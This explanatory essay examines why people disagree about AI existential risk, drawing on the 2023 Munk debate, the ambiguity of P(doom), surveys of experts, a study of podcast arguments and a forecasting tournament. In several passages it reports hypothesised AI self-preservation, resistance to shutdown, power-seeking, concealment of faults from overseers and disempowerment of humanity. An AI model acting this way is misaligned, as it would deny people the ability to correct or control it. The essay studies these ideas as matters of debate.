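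Byrnes thinks all this is irrelevant. He argues that if astronomers saw a giant meteor due to hit the Earth in 2123, nobody would object to calling it an existential threat. He was especially annoyed that Bengio nearly conceded that the danger was worth worrying about only if it was less than 20 years away. Bengio evidently did not believe that, because he had told The Hub the same day that work had to start now "whether it's three years or 30 years". In this case, the debate stage seems to have made his view less clear than it was in a calm interview.

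Timelines still had some relevance, because the motion used the present tense "poses" and a listener could fairly take it to be about a threat from the AI research of 2023. Mitchell told The Hub that she couldn't possibly say what AI would be like in 500 years, which suggests that she was answering a question about the near future.

Byrnes thought both sides made real arguments while also signalling to the audience how to feel, which he calls a good way to win a debate but a bad way to get at the truth. He gives no examples, but they are easy to find. Von Wendt reports that Mitchell repeatedly dismissed the other side's worries as science fiction and ungrounded speculation, which makes the people who hold them seem unserious. In his interview, Tegmark compared people who dismiss the risk to the characters in *Don't Look Up*, a film about people who ignore an approaching comet. The motion's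 wording contributed a little, because "existential threat" is an alarming phrase, but a vote at the end gives speakers a reason to influence the audience's mood whatever the motion is.

Some people want a public debate for this kind of contest. In October 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander challenged the psychologist Steven Pinker to debate AI in public. Pinker replied with an open letter, objecting that in-person debates seem confrontational and not truth-seeking. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) agreed but said that truth had not been the purpose. He considered Pinker's writing on the subject dishonourable and joked that California law forbids duels.

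All four speakers and the moderator kept moving from whether AI is dangerous to what governments or companies should do about it. LeCun argued that developers should make AI open source, so that anyone can use and modify it. Doing so could be good or bad policy at almost any level of risk. Byrnes makes a comparison with alcoholism, which he considers a big problem even though he doesn't want Prohibition back. Similarly, he thought the risk from AI was very large but weakly opposed a proposed ban on large training runs.

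This is the shift from inquiry to deliberation that Walton describes, and the motion pushed the speakers towards it. The motion was about "AI research and development", which all four speakers worked in and many in the audience might want to stop or protect. A motion about "future AI systems" would have sounded less like an accusation.

**Which problem deserves attention.** Mitchell argued in both her opening and closing statements that talk of extinction distracts from present harms such as misinformation and bias. Byrnes objects that one could say the same of any two problems, and that the argument assumes the motion is false. If AI has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone, that risk deserves attention even if it takes some away from other problems.

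Byrnes is right about the logic, but the motion put Mitchell in an awkward position. She told The Hub that AI could magnify disinformation and bias and perhaps disrupt economies, but that none of this was existential. Anyone who takes AI's harms seriously but doesn't expect extinction has to argue against the motion, and will naturally want to explain that they are not defending AI in general. Mitchell also feared that talk of extreme scenarios could lead humanity to miss out on some of AI's benefits. That is a reason to be careful about calling AI an existential threat in public, but it doesn't show that the claim is false.

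### How the motion could have been clearer

Griffiths told Mitchell that the organisers had chosen the word "existential" as "a high bar". He defined it in close to the usual way, as the end of civilisation or a setback it could never recover from. But that bar applied only to how bad the outcome had to be, and the motion set no minimum for how likely it was. Tegmark could therefore argue on stage, "We're just arguing that the risk is not zero percent." LeCun replied that the risk was negligible. The two claims are compatible, since a risk of one in a billion is both above zero and negligible.

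The missing threshold made the speakers seem closer than they were. In Von Wendt's summary, Tegmark estimated the risk at above 10 per cent, while LeCun compared it to the risk of being wiped out by an asteroid, which Tegmark put at one in 100 million. The two estimates differ by a factor of at least ten million.

Loosely stated probabilities can mislead people who agree with the speaker as well as those who don't. Von Wendt agreed with Bengio and had followed the debate closely enough to tabulate everyone's views, but he first recorded Bengio as giving a 10 to 50 per cent chance of existential catastrophe. Bengio then wrote in to say that the figure was for the arrival of superhuman AI, and that it came from a show of hands among researchers at a workshop.

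The wording of a motion can also draw speakers into a dispute about definitions. In an earlier podcast debate for the same organiser, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Mitchell argued over whether "the quest for true AI" is among the gravest threats to humanity's survival. *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates* recounts that they spent a good deal of the time on the meaning of "intelligence". Mitchell held that a truly intelligent machine would understand what people meant by incomplete instructions, and that a machine that didn't should not be called intelligent. If "true AI" must understand us in this way, the definition rules out part of the danger the speakers were meant to debate.

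A more precise motion for Toronto might have been "If safety research continues at its present pace, AI has at least a 1 per cent chance of causing human extinction by 2100." This would settle whether safety work counts, what period the motion covers and how likely the threat has to be. Language models would then matter only as evidence about that risk. But the motion would sell fewer tickets, do less to keep speakers away from policy, and do nothing to stop them from trying to sway the audience's mood.

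### What clearer wording would not have settled

Byrnes thought misunderstanding was only part of the problem. He also listed the beliefs he would try to change if he wanted to bring LeCun and Mitchell closer to his own view.

He would start by questioning Mitchell's confidence about timing. He thinks nobody should be 99 per cent sure that a given advance in AI is more than 30 years away, and that 30 years is well within the foreseeable future anyway. He would then argue that a machine can have common sense about facts without caring about right and wrong, as some human sociopaths do. So even if an intelligent machine would know what we meant, as Mitchell claims, it might not care. Finally, he would dispute the idea that a threat needs a tested mathematical model before people take it seriously. He says people would worry without one if astronomers saw a fleet of alien spaceships approaching.

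Byrnes's disagreement with LeCun is mainly technical. LeCun believes he knows roughly how to build human-level AI that stays subservient, and Byrnes expects that the same design would produce systems that pursue their own interests with no regard for people. Byrnes thinks that if LeCun came to agree with him, many of LeCun's other arguments would fail too, including the argument that good people's AI will stop bad people's AI, since the good people would have no safe AI to use. LeCun had told The Hub that the language models of 2023 were "intrinsically unsafe", and that he wasn't worried because he had a potential solution, though nobody had built it yet, "so we don't know if it works".

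## Is the disagreement about words, values or how the world works?

Better wording would have cleared up some of the confusion in Toronto, but Byrnes still expected to disagree with LeCun about how AI systems will behave. The kind of disagreement matters because people can sort out a misunderstood word in a few minutes, but may need years of research to settle how machines will behave. Research alone won't settle a disagreement about what people ought to want.

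### A test for verbal disputes

In *Verbal Disputes*, the philosopher David Chalmers calls a dispute verbal when it arises entirely from a disagreement about what a word means. He borrows an example from William James, in which a man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them. People disagree about whether the man goes round the squirrel. He does if "go round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of it, but not if it means being in front of the squirrel, then beside it, then behind it, because the squirrel always faces him. Everyone agrees on who moved where, so the dispute ends once they separate the two meanings.

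People often can't define their own terms well, so Chalmers proposes a test that doesn't require definitions. The two people stop using the disputed word and its synonyms, then look for a sentence in other words that they still disagree about. The sentence must also be part of the original dispute, which roughly means that settling it either way would settle that dispute too. If they find one, they have a real disagreement and a clearer statement of it. If they can't, they were probably arguing only about the word, as people usually are when they argue over whether Pluto is a planet. Chalmers allows an exception for words, possibly including "good", that are so basic that no others can replace them.

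We can try this on "AI is an existential threat". Without the words "existential" and "threat", Tegmark could still say that AI has more than a 10 per cent chance of wiping out humanity, and LeCun could still compare the risk to that from an asteroid. Their dispute was therefore only partly verbal. The verbal part arose because the motion left open whether to count future safety work.

Two people might both expect AI to end up running the world permanently, with everyone alive and comfortable, and agree on how bad that would be. If only one of them calls it an existential threat, they can find nothing to disagree about once they stop using the phrase. The same sentence can start a real dispute between one pair of people and a verbal one between another, so Chalmers applies the test to particular people rather than to sentences in general.

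People can also agree only in words. Two people may both call AI an existential threat when one means extinction and the other means a loss of control, and each may think the outcome the other fears won't happen.

Chalmers also thinks some arguments over words are worth having. Whether an act counts as "torture" or "terrorism" affects how people respond to it, even if they already agree on what happened. "Existential threat" is probably a similar case, since a government that accepts the phrase may find it easier to justify emergency powers. Someone could reasonably resist the phrase while accepting all the probability estimates behind it.

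### One forecast, many values of P(doom)

People who give a P(doom) rarely say which outcome, period and assumptions they have in mind. Some of them count permanent disempowerment as doom. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) uses this term for people losing any real influence over the long-term future and any realistic way to get it back, possibly while remaining alive and prosperous.

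Suppose two colleagues agree that superintelligence has a 40 per cent chance of arriving by 2040 and an 80 per cent chance of arriving by 2100. They also agree that, with the safety work they expect, its arrival would have a 5 per cent chance of quickly causing extinction and a 15 per cent chance of quickly causing permanent disempowerment without extinction. With no safety work at all, they think the two chances together would come to 50 per cent. From these shared beliefs, either colleague could honestly give any of these answers:

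| What the person takes "P(doom)" to mean | P(doom) |
|---|---|
| Extinction by 2040 | 2% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 4% |
| Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 | 16% |
| Extinction or permanent disempowerment, if superintelligence arrives | 20% |
| Extinction or permanent disempowerment, if superintelligence arrives and nobody works on safety | 50% |

If one colleague says 2 per cent and the other says 50, they'll seem to be 25-fold apart while agreeing about everything.

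The essay *Stop talking about p(doom)* recommends dropping the term for this reason. People who disagree about whether AI will kill us within ten years may actually disagree about whether language models can lead to human-level AI. If they assume superintelligence from the start, that question no longer matters, and they would be more likely to disagree about how hard superintelligence is to align.

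A commenter on the essay describes a worse mix-up. Alice and Bob both think AI will very probably disempower humanity without killing everyone. Alice counts this as doom and gives a P(doom) of 90 per cent. Bob counts only deaths, gives 5 per cent, and says that building AI is worth the risk. Alice wrongly concludes that Bob expects things to go well. He expects almost the same future as she does but accepts it as a consequence of building AI. Because they define "doom" differently, their disagreement about values looks like a disagreement about what will happen.

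Surveys show how much wording can matter. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, some of whom each answered one of three versions of a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5 per cent when the question asked how likely future AI advances were to cause this outcome, and also 5 per cent when it added a limit of 100 years. When the question asked how likely the outcome was to come from people's inability to control advanced AI, the median was 10 per cent. As a group, the researchers were inconsistent, because failing to control AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause the outcome.

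A survey at a Harvard event used an adapted version of the general question, with the word "unimpeded" added in brackets. The audience's average answer before the event was 50.5 per cent, compared with 16.2 per cent among the AI researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) lists the added word among the likely reasons for the difference, along with a self-selected audience and more than two years of progress in AI.

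Even the word "probability" can mislead. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) imagines a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. From these, you might estimate the chance of rolling a star at one in three. The chance could be as low as one in six, if the unseen sides are all blank, or as high as four in six, if they all have stars. An expert who gives a P(doom) could likewise be reporting a best guess, the strength of the evidence for catastrophe, or how far the evidence leaves catastrophe open.

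Lohn shows that two groups could agree on the case for catastrophe and still give very different probabilities. He uses a study in which a concerned group put the risk at 25 per cent and a sceptical group put it at 0.1 per cent. He treats probability as the evidence for catastrophe divided by the total evidence for and against it. Both groups could rate the evidence for catastrophe at 0.0005 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the concerned group rated the evidence against it at 0.0015, they would get 25 per cent. If the sceptical group rated it at 0.4995, they would get 0.1 per cent. The groups would then disagree only about the case against catastrophe and how much remains unknown. This is only a mathematical possibility, and Lohn thinks the reasons the two groups gave suggest that they do see the case for catastrophe differently.

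Ambiguity therefore explains some of the spread in P(doom), but probably not most of it. Even among researchers in the 2023 survey who read the same wording, the version with the 100-year limit, half answered 5 per cent or less and at least two in five answered 10 per cent or more.

People can also give the same P(doom) for different reasons. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) points out that scenarios with the same P(doom) can differ in what they imply for economic growth and human welfare.

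### Would sceptics worry more if they knew the arguments?

Two people can use words the same way and still disagree because one has never come across the other's arguments. Field designed the survey of 111 AI experts partly to look for such gaps in knowledge. Most of the people he emailed had written papers for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. He added about 100 doctoral students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts and the fellows of a Cambridge AI safety programme. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics.

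Field asked respondents how far they agreed with nine statements and looked at which answers went together. People who thought that future AIs would be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that we can always turn off an AI that misbehaves, and that others overstate the risk of catastrophe. People who expected advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control tended to think that researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. Field grouped statements rather than people into these "tool" and "agent" clusters, and counted correlations as low as 0.25, which helps explain why the two camps overlapped so much.

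The main argument for expecting such drives is instrumental convergence. An AI system that plans ahead to reach a goal, such as curing a disease or winning at chess, is less likely to succeed if somebody switches it off, so staying on is useful to it. Money, computing power and freedom from interference are also useful for nearly any goal. A capable planner might therefore pursue all of these even though nobody gave it a desire for them. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that this depends on the system and its constraints, and that the argument doesn't imply every capable AI must seek power or resist being stopped.

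According to the abstract of Field's paper, 21 per cent of experts had heard of instrumental convergence. But in the detailed results, 21 per cent knew it well or fairly well, and about another 16 per cent knew a little about it.

Unfamiliarity was weakly associated with lower concern. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and agreeing that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in answers. The link looks stronger in another result, where 15 per cent of people familiar with "scalable oversight" (the problem of supervising AI systems that become more capable than their supervisors) thought we can always turn an AI off, compared with 41 per cent of the others.

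Field suggests that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research more than from disagreement with it. The correlation between familiarity and concern can't show this, since people may have worried first and read afterwards. The sample's few safety researchers could also account for much of the correlation, because they learn the vocabulary as part of their job and were far more concerned than everyone else.

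People can also come across an idea, or work it out, without learning the term for it. Most respondents didn't know what "instrumental convergence" meant, but 51 per cent agreed that self-preservation and control drives will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs.

Field's survey also included a small experiment on whether explanation changes minds. He randomly assigned each person one of four short readings and asked for their views before and after. Three were warnings about technology, including an excerpt by Stuart Russell on alignment and a dramatic account of near-term AI progress by Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a magazine article about AI that didn't mention extinction. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to show that the readings had any effect, so the experiment doesn't support the idea that sceptics only need to hear the argument. It could easily have missed a modest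 effect, though, because only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, about 22 per reading, and they read for less than five minutes.

Some of the written comments suggest why. One respondent complained that a reading extended a trend line into the future, and said by the same logic Moore's law would eventually give us transistors smaller than the smallest meaningful length in physics. This person understood the argument and thought it was bad.

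Each side can suspect the other of ignorance. In the 2023 survey, *Thousands of AI Authors* asked 671 researchers how far people's concerns about future AI come from misunderstanding AI research, and 55 per cent answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". The respondents may have had the general public in mind. Still, if a sceptic thinks worry comes from not understanding machine learning, and a worried researcher thinks scepticism comes from not reading the safety literature, each will start the conversation expecting to teach the other.

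### Where the arguments of podcast guests part

Koçak and colleagues looked for the source of the disagreement in long interviews, where people have hours to explain themselves. They used almost all of the first 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, which were published between 2018 and 2026 and are mostly about science and technology.

Two language models separately summarised what each guest said about the risks and effects of AI, and a third combined the summaries. The models then broke each argument into a conclusion and its premises, adding any unstated premises the argument needed. About three-quarters of the conclusions relied on at least one unstated premise. The models paired every optimistic conclusion about existential risk with every pessimistic one by a different speaker. They then checked whether one person could consistently hold both conclusions in each of the 9,182 pairs.

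In 18 per cent of the pairs on existential risk, one person could hold both views without contradiction. These speakers sounded opposed but were talking past each other in one sense of the phrase. The share was much higher for AI's effect on jobs (63 per cent) and on human relationships (74 per cent). Guests who disagreed about existential risk were therefore unusually likely to be disagreeing about the same thing.

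For the other pairs, the models looked for clashing premises and sorted them into five types. They also separated "root" divergences from those that would disappear if the speakers resolved a root. The table below shows the results for existential risk. Its examples paraphrase guests' premises, except in the row on values.

| Type of premise | Example | Share of all premises | Share of root divergences |
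|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Adding guardrails step by step will keep AI safe | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | Superintelligence will arrive gradually | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Fact, past or present | No complex software has stayed free of bugs for ever | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value | Human extinction would be unacceptable | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| Definition | A claim that nobody can test is not science | about 5% | about 4% |

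Comparing the last two columns shows that speakers clashed over forecasts more than twice as often as they would have if they were equally likely to clash over any premise, and over facts only half as often. Definitions caused very few of the root divergences, so defining terms is unlikely to end the dispute.

### LeCun against Yampolskiy

The models traced seven disagreements between LeCun and Yampolskiy to three underlying ones. The first is over a forecast, since LeCun expects developers to work up gradually from systems as smart as a cat, adding guardrails as they go, while Yampolskiy expects systems that keep improving and eventually rewrite themselves. The second is over a causal question, whether good AI systems could defeat rogue ones or whether an existential failure leaves no second chance. The third is over whether the historical pattern LeCun cites, in which countermeasures follow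 breakthroughs, applies to a disaster from which nobody recovers.

According to the models, the other four divergences follow from the forecast. One of them is over analogies. LeCun's is the turbojet, which engineers made safer as they made it better, while Yampolskiy's is the perpetual motion machine. Koçak and colleagues conclude that the two men's values don't clash, since both consider extinction unacceptable.

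Chalmers's test reveals a difference that the models missed. LeCun concludes that the risks are manageable, and Yampolskiy concludes that nobody can guarantee permanent safety. One person could believe both, as most of us do about flying. If they stopped using the words "safe" and "control", they would find that Yampolskiy wants a permanent guarantee, while LeCun wants something more like the reliability of a jet engine. So they differ partly over how much safety is enough, which is a question about values. Whatever words they used, they would still disagree about the likelihood of catastrophe, which Yampolskiy considers almost certain and LeCun considers very unlikely.

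The forecast probably isn't a root cause of the disagreement either. AI could improve gradually and still end up rewriting itself. Even if the two men agreed that progress will be gradual, Yampolskiy would still deny that anyone can prove a self-modifying system safe, so their disagreement about this wouldn't disappear as the models predicted.

### Where values matter more

The disagreement about AI companions is about values. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the companion chatbot company Replika, told Fridman that conversational AI can reduce loneliness and that developers can measure and improve its effects. Andrew Huberman, a neuroscientist and podcaster, worries about AI's growing presence in relationships because he thinks real human contact is better. He doubts that feeling better thanks to a machine is the same kind of good as human company. He doesn't dispute Kuyda's measurements, so a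 larger trial showing that users felt less lonely wouldn't resolve his doubt.

Across all the guests who disagreed about AI and relationships, values made up 33.4 per cent of divergences, compared with 25.6 per cent of premises. Definitions, such as what counts as a genuine relationship, also made up a larger share of divergences than of premises, by 3.7 percentage points. Neither difference is statistically significant, because the comparison covers only 36 optimistic and 29 pessimistic conclusions. Causal claims were the largest source of root divergences, at 42.3 per cent. Values probably matter more in this debate than in the one about extinction, but the Kuyda and Huberman pair makes the difference look larger than it is.

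The essay *What Are the Real Questions in AI?* argues that even disputes about what governments should do about AI often rest on unstated forecasts. It contrasts two predictions from 2023. The economist Tyler Cowen guessed that advanced AI would add a quarter to half a percentage point to annual growth in the United States. Christiano saw a 15 per cent chance that by 2030 there would be an AI able to build a Dyson sphere, a structure that captures the sun's entire energy output. Someone who shares Cowen's expectation will find emergency controls on AI baffling, however much they care about safety. That's a good reason to ask about forecasts first, but people can share a forecast and still want opposite policies, as Alice and Bob do.

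### How far to trust the podcast study

Fridman chose all the guests, and their arguments lean towards science and technology. Interviews with more trade unionists or clergy might have revealed more conflict over values. The category of values is also broad, because Koçak and colleagues included disputes over what makes good grounds for belief. They acknowledge that their five types don't separate these disputes from disputes about the world. For example, the investor Marc Andreessen argued on the podcast that extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof. A disagreement about that standard of proof is different from a disagreement about whether extinction is bad.

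People checked only part of the language models' work. Two doctoral students reviewed 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation. But they compared the arguments with summaries that language models had written, so they would not have caught anything a summary left out. They also didn't check whether the models had classified the divergences correctly or picked the right roots. The LeCun and Yampolskiy example suggests that labelling the roots is the weakest step. The overall excess of causal and forecast divergences is more believable than any single label, because the researchers still found it when they counted every divergence and not just the roots.

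The main limit is that the speakers were not answering each other. Koçak and colleagues note that in a real exchange, clarification and concession can remove some divergences and open up others. Guests left 42.5 per cent of their value premises unspoken, so the models had to infer them, and a wrong guess could hide a real conflict or create a false one. If the two had spoken directly, LeCun could have asked Yampolskiy whether a one-in-a-million risk would be acceptable. The researchers are somewhat reassured by a months-long project in which opposing forecasters did question each other, because it also traced their disagreement mainly to different views of how the world works.

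### Matching the conversation to the disagreement

Koçak and colleagues suggest a different remedy for each type of disagreement. People who disagree about definitions need translation. They can explain what they mean by a word, as Ines did when she told Piotr that she counted a permanent loss of control as doom, or they can stop using the word. This is worth doing first because it's quick and shows what else they disagree about. People who disagree about facts can collect the data or, if one of them already has it, the other can ask for it.

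Resolving a disagreement about forecasts takes time as well as discussion. Ines and Piotr could each write down what they expect AI systems to do by the end of next year, with probabilities, and meet again then to compare their forecasts with what happened. This will help only if their views imply different things about next year. If Ines expects everything to look fine until it's too late, they will learn very little from a year in which nothing goes wrong.

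A causal disagreement calls for what Walton terms an inquiry, where people look for evidence together. Piotr thinks dangerous faults will show up early, and Ines thinks a capable system will hide them. They could ask researchers to plant a fault in a model, train the model to conceal it, and see whether a separate team can find it. The result wouldn't settle what a superintelligence could hide, but it would give them some evidence to discuss instead of only their intuitions.

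None of this will help Alice and Bob, who already expect nearly the same future. Bob would accept human disempowerment in exchange for what AI offers, and Alice wouldn't. Each could argue in terms of what the other cares about, or they could negotiate. For instance, Bob might agree to slower development if Alice accepted that it will go ahead.

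## Do forecasts converge when experts and superforecasters exchange arguments?

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies how people make predictions, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It gave people with opposing views on AI and other dangers four months to respond to each other, with cash prizes for those who explained themselves best. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the journal article on the tournament, that neither side materially changed the other's views.

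### How the tournament worked

The tournament had 169 participants, of whom 80 were experts and 89 were superforecasters. Only 32 of the experts specialised in AI, while the others worked on nuclear war, biological threats, climate change or long-run risks in general. *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) is a long interview with Karger, an economist who helped run the tournament.

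Everyone began by forecasting alone. The superforecasters then joined teams of superforecasters and the experts joined teams of experts, and each team revised its forecasts together. In the third stage, the organisers merged the teams so that experts and superforecasters had to engage with each other. Finally, each team read the other teams' forecasts and revised once more. Participants explained their forecasts at every stage, writing about five million words in total. Teammates voted on whose comments and explanations had been most useful, and the winners received cash.

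The organisers had spent about six months writing definitions, some of them pages long, so participants were much less likely than the speakers in Toronto to talk about different things without noticing. For example, a "catastrophe" meant the death of at least a tenth of the world's population within five years, and participants forecast it separately from extinction.

The tournament was only partly a debate, despite its name, because its prize for useful comments rewarded people for telling their teammates something new, even if nobody changed sides. The organisers didn't run a second version in which people tried only to understand each other, so the results can't show whether a dialogue would have done better.

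### How far apart they finished

The table gives each group's median forecast for 2100 at the end of the tournament. The experts in each row are specialists in that risk.

| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes a catastrophe | 12% | 2.13% |
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear war causes human extinction | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| A natural event, such as an asteroid impact, causes human extinction | 0.004% | Almost the same |

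Karger had thought the experts might simply be more pessimistic about everything. The last row is evidence against this, because the two groups agreed about the risk from asteroids, which scientists can estimate from a record of millions of years of impacts.

They were also fairly close on how fast AI would improve. The organisers defined an advanced AI system by a long list of abilities, and the median forecast for its arrival was 2046 among experts and 2060 among superforecasters. They differed much more about the consequences. Experts on AI saw a 25 per cent chance that world economic growth would exceed 15 per cent in some year before 2100, while superforecasters put it at 2 to 3 per cent. In their written arguments, the more worried participants expected people to keep handing work to powerful systems, while the less worried ones expected regulation or collective caution to stop people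 from using risky ones.

Disagreement about when advanced AI will arrive explains part of the gap. According to the *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, the superforecasters more than quadrupled their forecast of extinction by AI when they assumed that AI would reach human level, or transform the world, by 2070. That raises it from 0.38 per cent to a little over 1.5 per cent, about half of what the experts forecast without that assumption.

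In the private forecasts at the start of the tournament, the median for extinction was 6 per cent among the AI experts and 0.5 per cent among the superforecasters. By the end, the gap had shrunk from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6. Both groups became less worried, so the superforecasters did not move towards the experts. The gap narrowed only because the experts' median, which started higher, fell by more percentage points. The experts' median was 12 times as high as the superforecasters' at the start and still 8 times as high at the end.

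Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that he wouldn't put much weight on even this change. It is statistically significant by the usual test, but that test assumes the forecasts are independent, and these people had spent months reading each other's arguments. News about AI safety during those months could also have reassured the experts. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, so some of the fall may reflect which experts stayed.

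Some exchanges changed minds. Karger, who followed the discussions as they happened, saw participants thank someone for pointing out a fact they had overlooked and then revise a forecast. In other, unproductive exchanges, an expert would cite the estimates in *The Precipice*, a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, and a superforecaster would reply that one random philosopher's opinion isn't evidence.

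### Why ideal reasoners would have agreed

Another person's opinion can in theory be very good evidence, even though the superforecaster's reply sounds sensible. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, summarise a theorem by Robert Aumann, which shows that people who meet three conditions must have identical estimates. They must be rational and Bayesian, meaning that they revise their beliefs by the rules of probability. They must have the same priors, which are the probabilities they would give before seeing any evidence. Their current estimates and their rationality must also be common knowledge, so that each knows these things, knows that the other knows them, and so on without end.

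The theorem doesn't require them to share their evidence. Suppose Ines and Piotr both start by giving a claim about AI a 10 per cent probability, or odds of 1 to 9. Each then reads a different confidential report. The findings Ines reads are four times as likely if the claim is true, which raises Ines's odds to 4 to 9, or 31 per cent. The findings Piotr reads are three times as likely if the claim is false, which lowers his odds to 1 to 27, or about 4 per cent.

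When they tell each other these numbers, each can work back from the shared 10 per cent to find how strong the other's evidence was. If the two reports are independent, both multiply the original odds by four and divide by three, arriving at 4 to 27, or 13 per cent, without having seen each other's report.

This calculation works only because Ines and Piotr know they started with the same prior. Bostrom and colleagues single out the assumption of identical priors as problematic, and it probably didn't hold in the tournament. Participants who thought one risk was high tended to think others were high too, which suggests that they arrived with different ideas of how fragile the world is. If Ines doesn't know Piotr's prior, she can't tell whether he says 4 per cent because he has seen strong evidence or because he never took the claim seriously.

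The estimates were not fully common knowledge. Participants could read each other's forecasts, yet Karger and colleagues found that strong believers in AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of it. Trust in each other's rationality may have been even scarcer. Three superforecasters told Karger that they didn't want to take part because they thought the experts were wrong. An expert could just as easily have thought that skill at predicting foreign elections is little help in predicting AI. Someone who thinks this way has no reason to change their forecast when they hear the other person's.

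Karger and colleagues' less flattering explanation is that participants may have looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, and done so more freely on questions whose answers would come too late to embarrass them. They write that the lack of movement would be puzzling if participants were Bayesians carefully weighing weak evidence about the distant future. In support, they report that strong believers in AI risk made especially extreme forecasts about the long run but not about the short run.

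This may be right, but the same pattern would appear if those people sincerely expected AI to improve exponentially, because an exponential curve looks almost flat at first. The claim also concerns only one side, and the superforecasters didn't change their forecasts either. Bayesians with different priors don't have to agree, so the lack of convergence doesn't by itself show that anyone was reasoning badly.

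### How the same evidence can widen a gap

Two people with different priors can interpret a piece of evidence the same way and end up further apart. Suppose a sceptic puts the risk at 0.1 per cent and a worried person puts it at 25 per cent, which were the medians of the two sides in a 2023 follow-up study. Researchers then find evidence that both consider ten times as likely if the risk is real as if it isn't.

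Each of them multiplies their odds by ten to account for this. The sceptic's odds go from 1:999 to 10:999, a probability of about 1 per cent. The worried person's odds go from 1:3 to 10:3, a probability of about 77 per cent. They agree completely about what the discovery means, but the gap between them has grown from 25 percentage points to 76.

The table continues the example with more independent discoveries of the same strength. Its last column uses log-odds, the logarithm of the odds. With base-ten logarithms, each piece of evidence that multiplies the odds by ten adds 1 to each person's log-odds.

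| Discoveries | Sceptic | Worried person | Gap in percentage points | Ratio of probabilities | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 25% | 24.9 | 250 | 2.52 |
| 1 | 1.0% | 76.9% | 75.9 | 78 | 2.52 |
| 2 | 9.1% | 97.1% | 88.0 | 11 | 2.52 |
| 3 | 50.0% | 99.7% | 49.7 | 2 | 2.52 |
| 4 | 90.9% | 99.97% | 9.1 | 1.1 | 2.52 |

After one or two discoveries, a researcher who measured the gap in percentage points would conclude that the evidence had polarised these people, while one who used the ratio would see them converging. The gap in log-odds never changes, because both people have responded equally strongly to the evidence. Log-odds are therefore the best of the three measures for finding out whether one side moved the other. But Karger points out that ratios matter to someone multiplying a probability by the cost of a disaster, while percentage points matter to someone who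 wants to get the risk below, say, 5 per cent.

Log-odds also help to explain the tournament result. When the AI experts went from 6 to 3 per cent, their odds fell by about half. If the superforecasters had found the same news and arguments equally reassuring, their odds would have halved too, taking them from 0.5 to 0.24 per cent. The gap between the groups would then have shrunk from 5.5 percentage points to 2.8, close to the 2.6 the organisers recorded. So nearly all of the apparent convergence is what we would expect if both groups had learned the same reassuring things and neither had persuaded the other. In log-odds, the gap narrowed by less than a fifth, from 1.10 to 0.91.

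### Was it a fair test of argument?

Critics of the tournament, including some participants, had more practical explanations for the deadlock. One was that the two groups barely engaged with each other. Participants had already been forecasting for months by the time they met, and some later wrote that they had run out of energy. They communicated through comment threads instead of live conversation, and one participant thought this was inadequate for such complicated subjects. Karger concedes that nobody had to spend a set number of hours on a disagreement, and that when two people were stuck, no moderator helped them find out why.

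Participants also faced too many questions. Besides forecasting every type of existential risk, each got a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions. So few people gave both an early and a late answer to these that the organisers couldn't measure convergence on them, which Karger calls a flaw.

Others doubted that the participants knew enough about AI. Fewer than one in five specialised in it, so superforecasters with questions about AI may often have got answers from experts in other fields, such as viruses or missiles. The experts were also unusual in that about 42 per cent had been to an effective altruist meetup, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. Worry about AI is common among effective altruists.

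These criticisms seem fair, and they limit what we can conclude from the result. Although the discussion lasted four months, many participants probably spent little of that time arguing about AI with the other side. In response to the criticisms, the institute ran the 2023 follow-up, an adversarial collaboration that dealt only with AI and required far more from each participant.

The forecasts may not measure beliefs very well. The organisers also surveyed several hundred members of the public, whose median forecast of extinction by AI was 2 per cent. When the same people were shown a list of unlikely events with their true probabilities, the median dropped to one in 30 million. The list changed the public's forecast by a factor of 600,000, while four months of argument changed the AI experts' forecast by a factor of two.

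Some members of the public picked the lowest number on the list, perhaps to mean "very unlikely". Experts who have thought about the question for years would presumably be harder to sway, but when Karger described the experiment in 2024, he had not tried it on them or on superforecasters. Without that test, we can't rule out that part of the gap between 3 per cent and 0.38 per cent comes from how the two groups use small numbers.

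### Who has been more accurate so far?

Events might settle the disagreement that argument couldn't. By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate overall, and that both did much better than the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple formulas, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that every trend would continue.

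Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

| What happened | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
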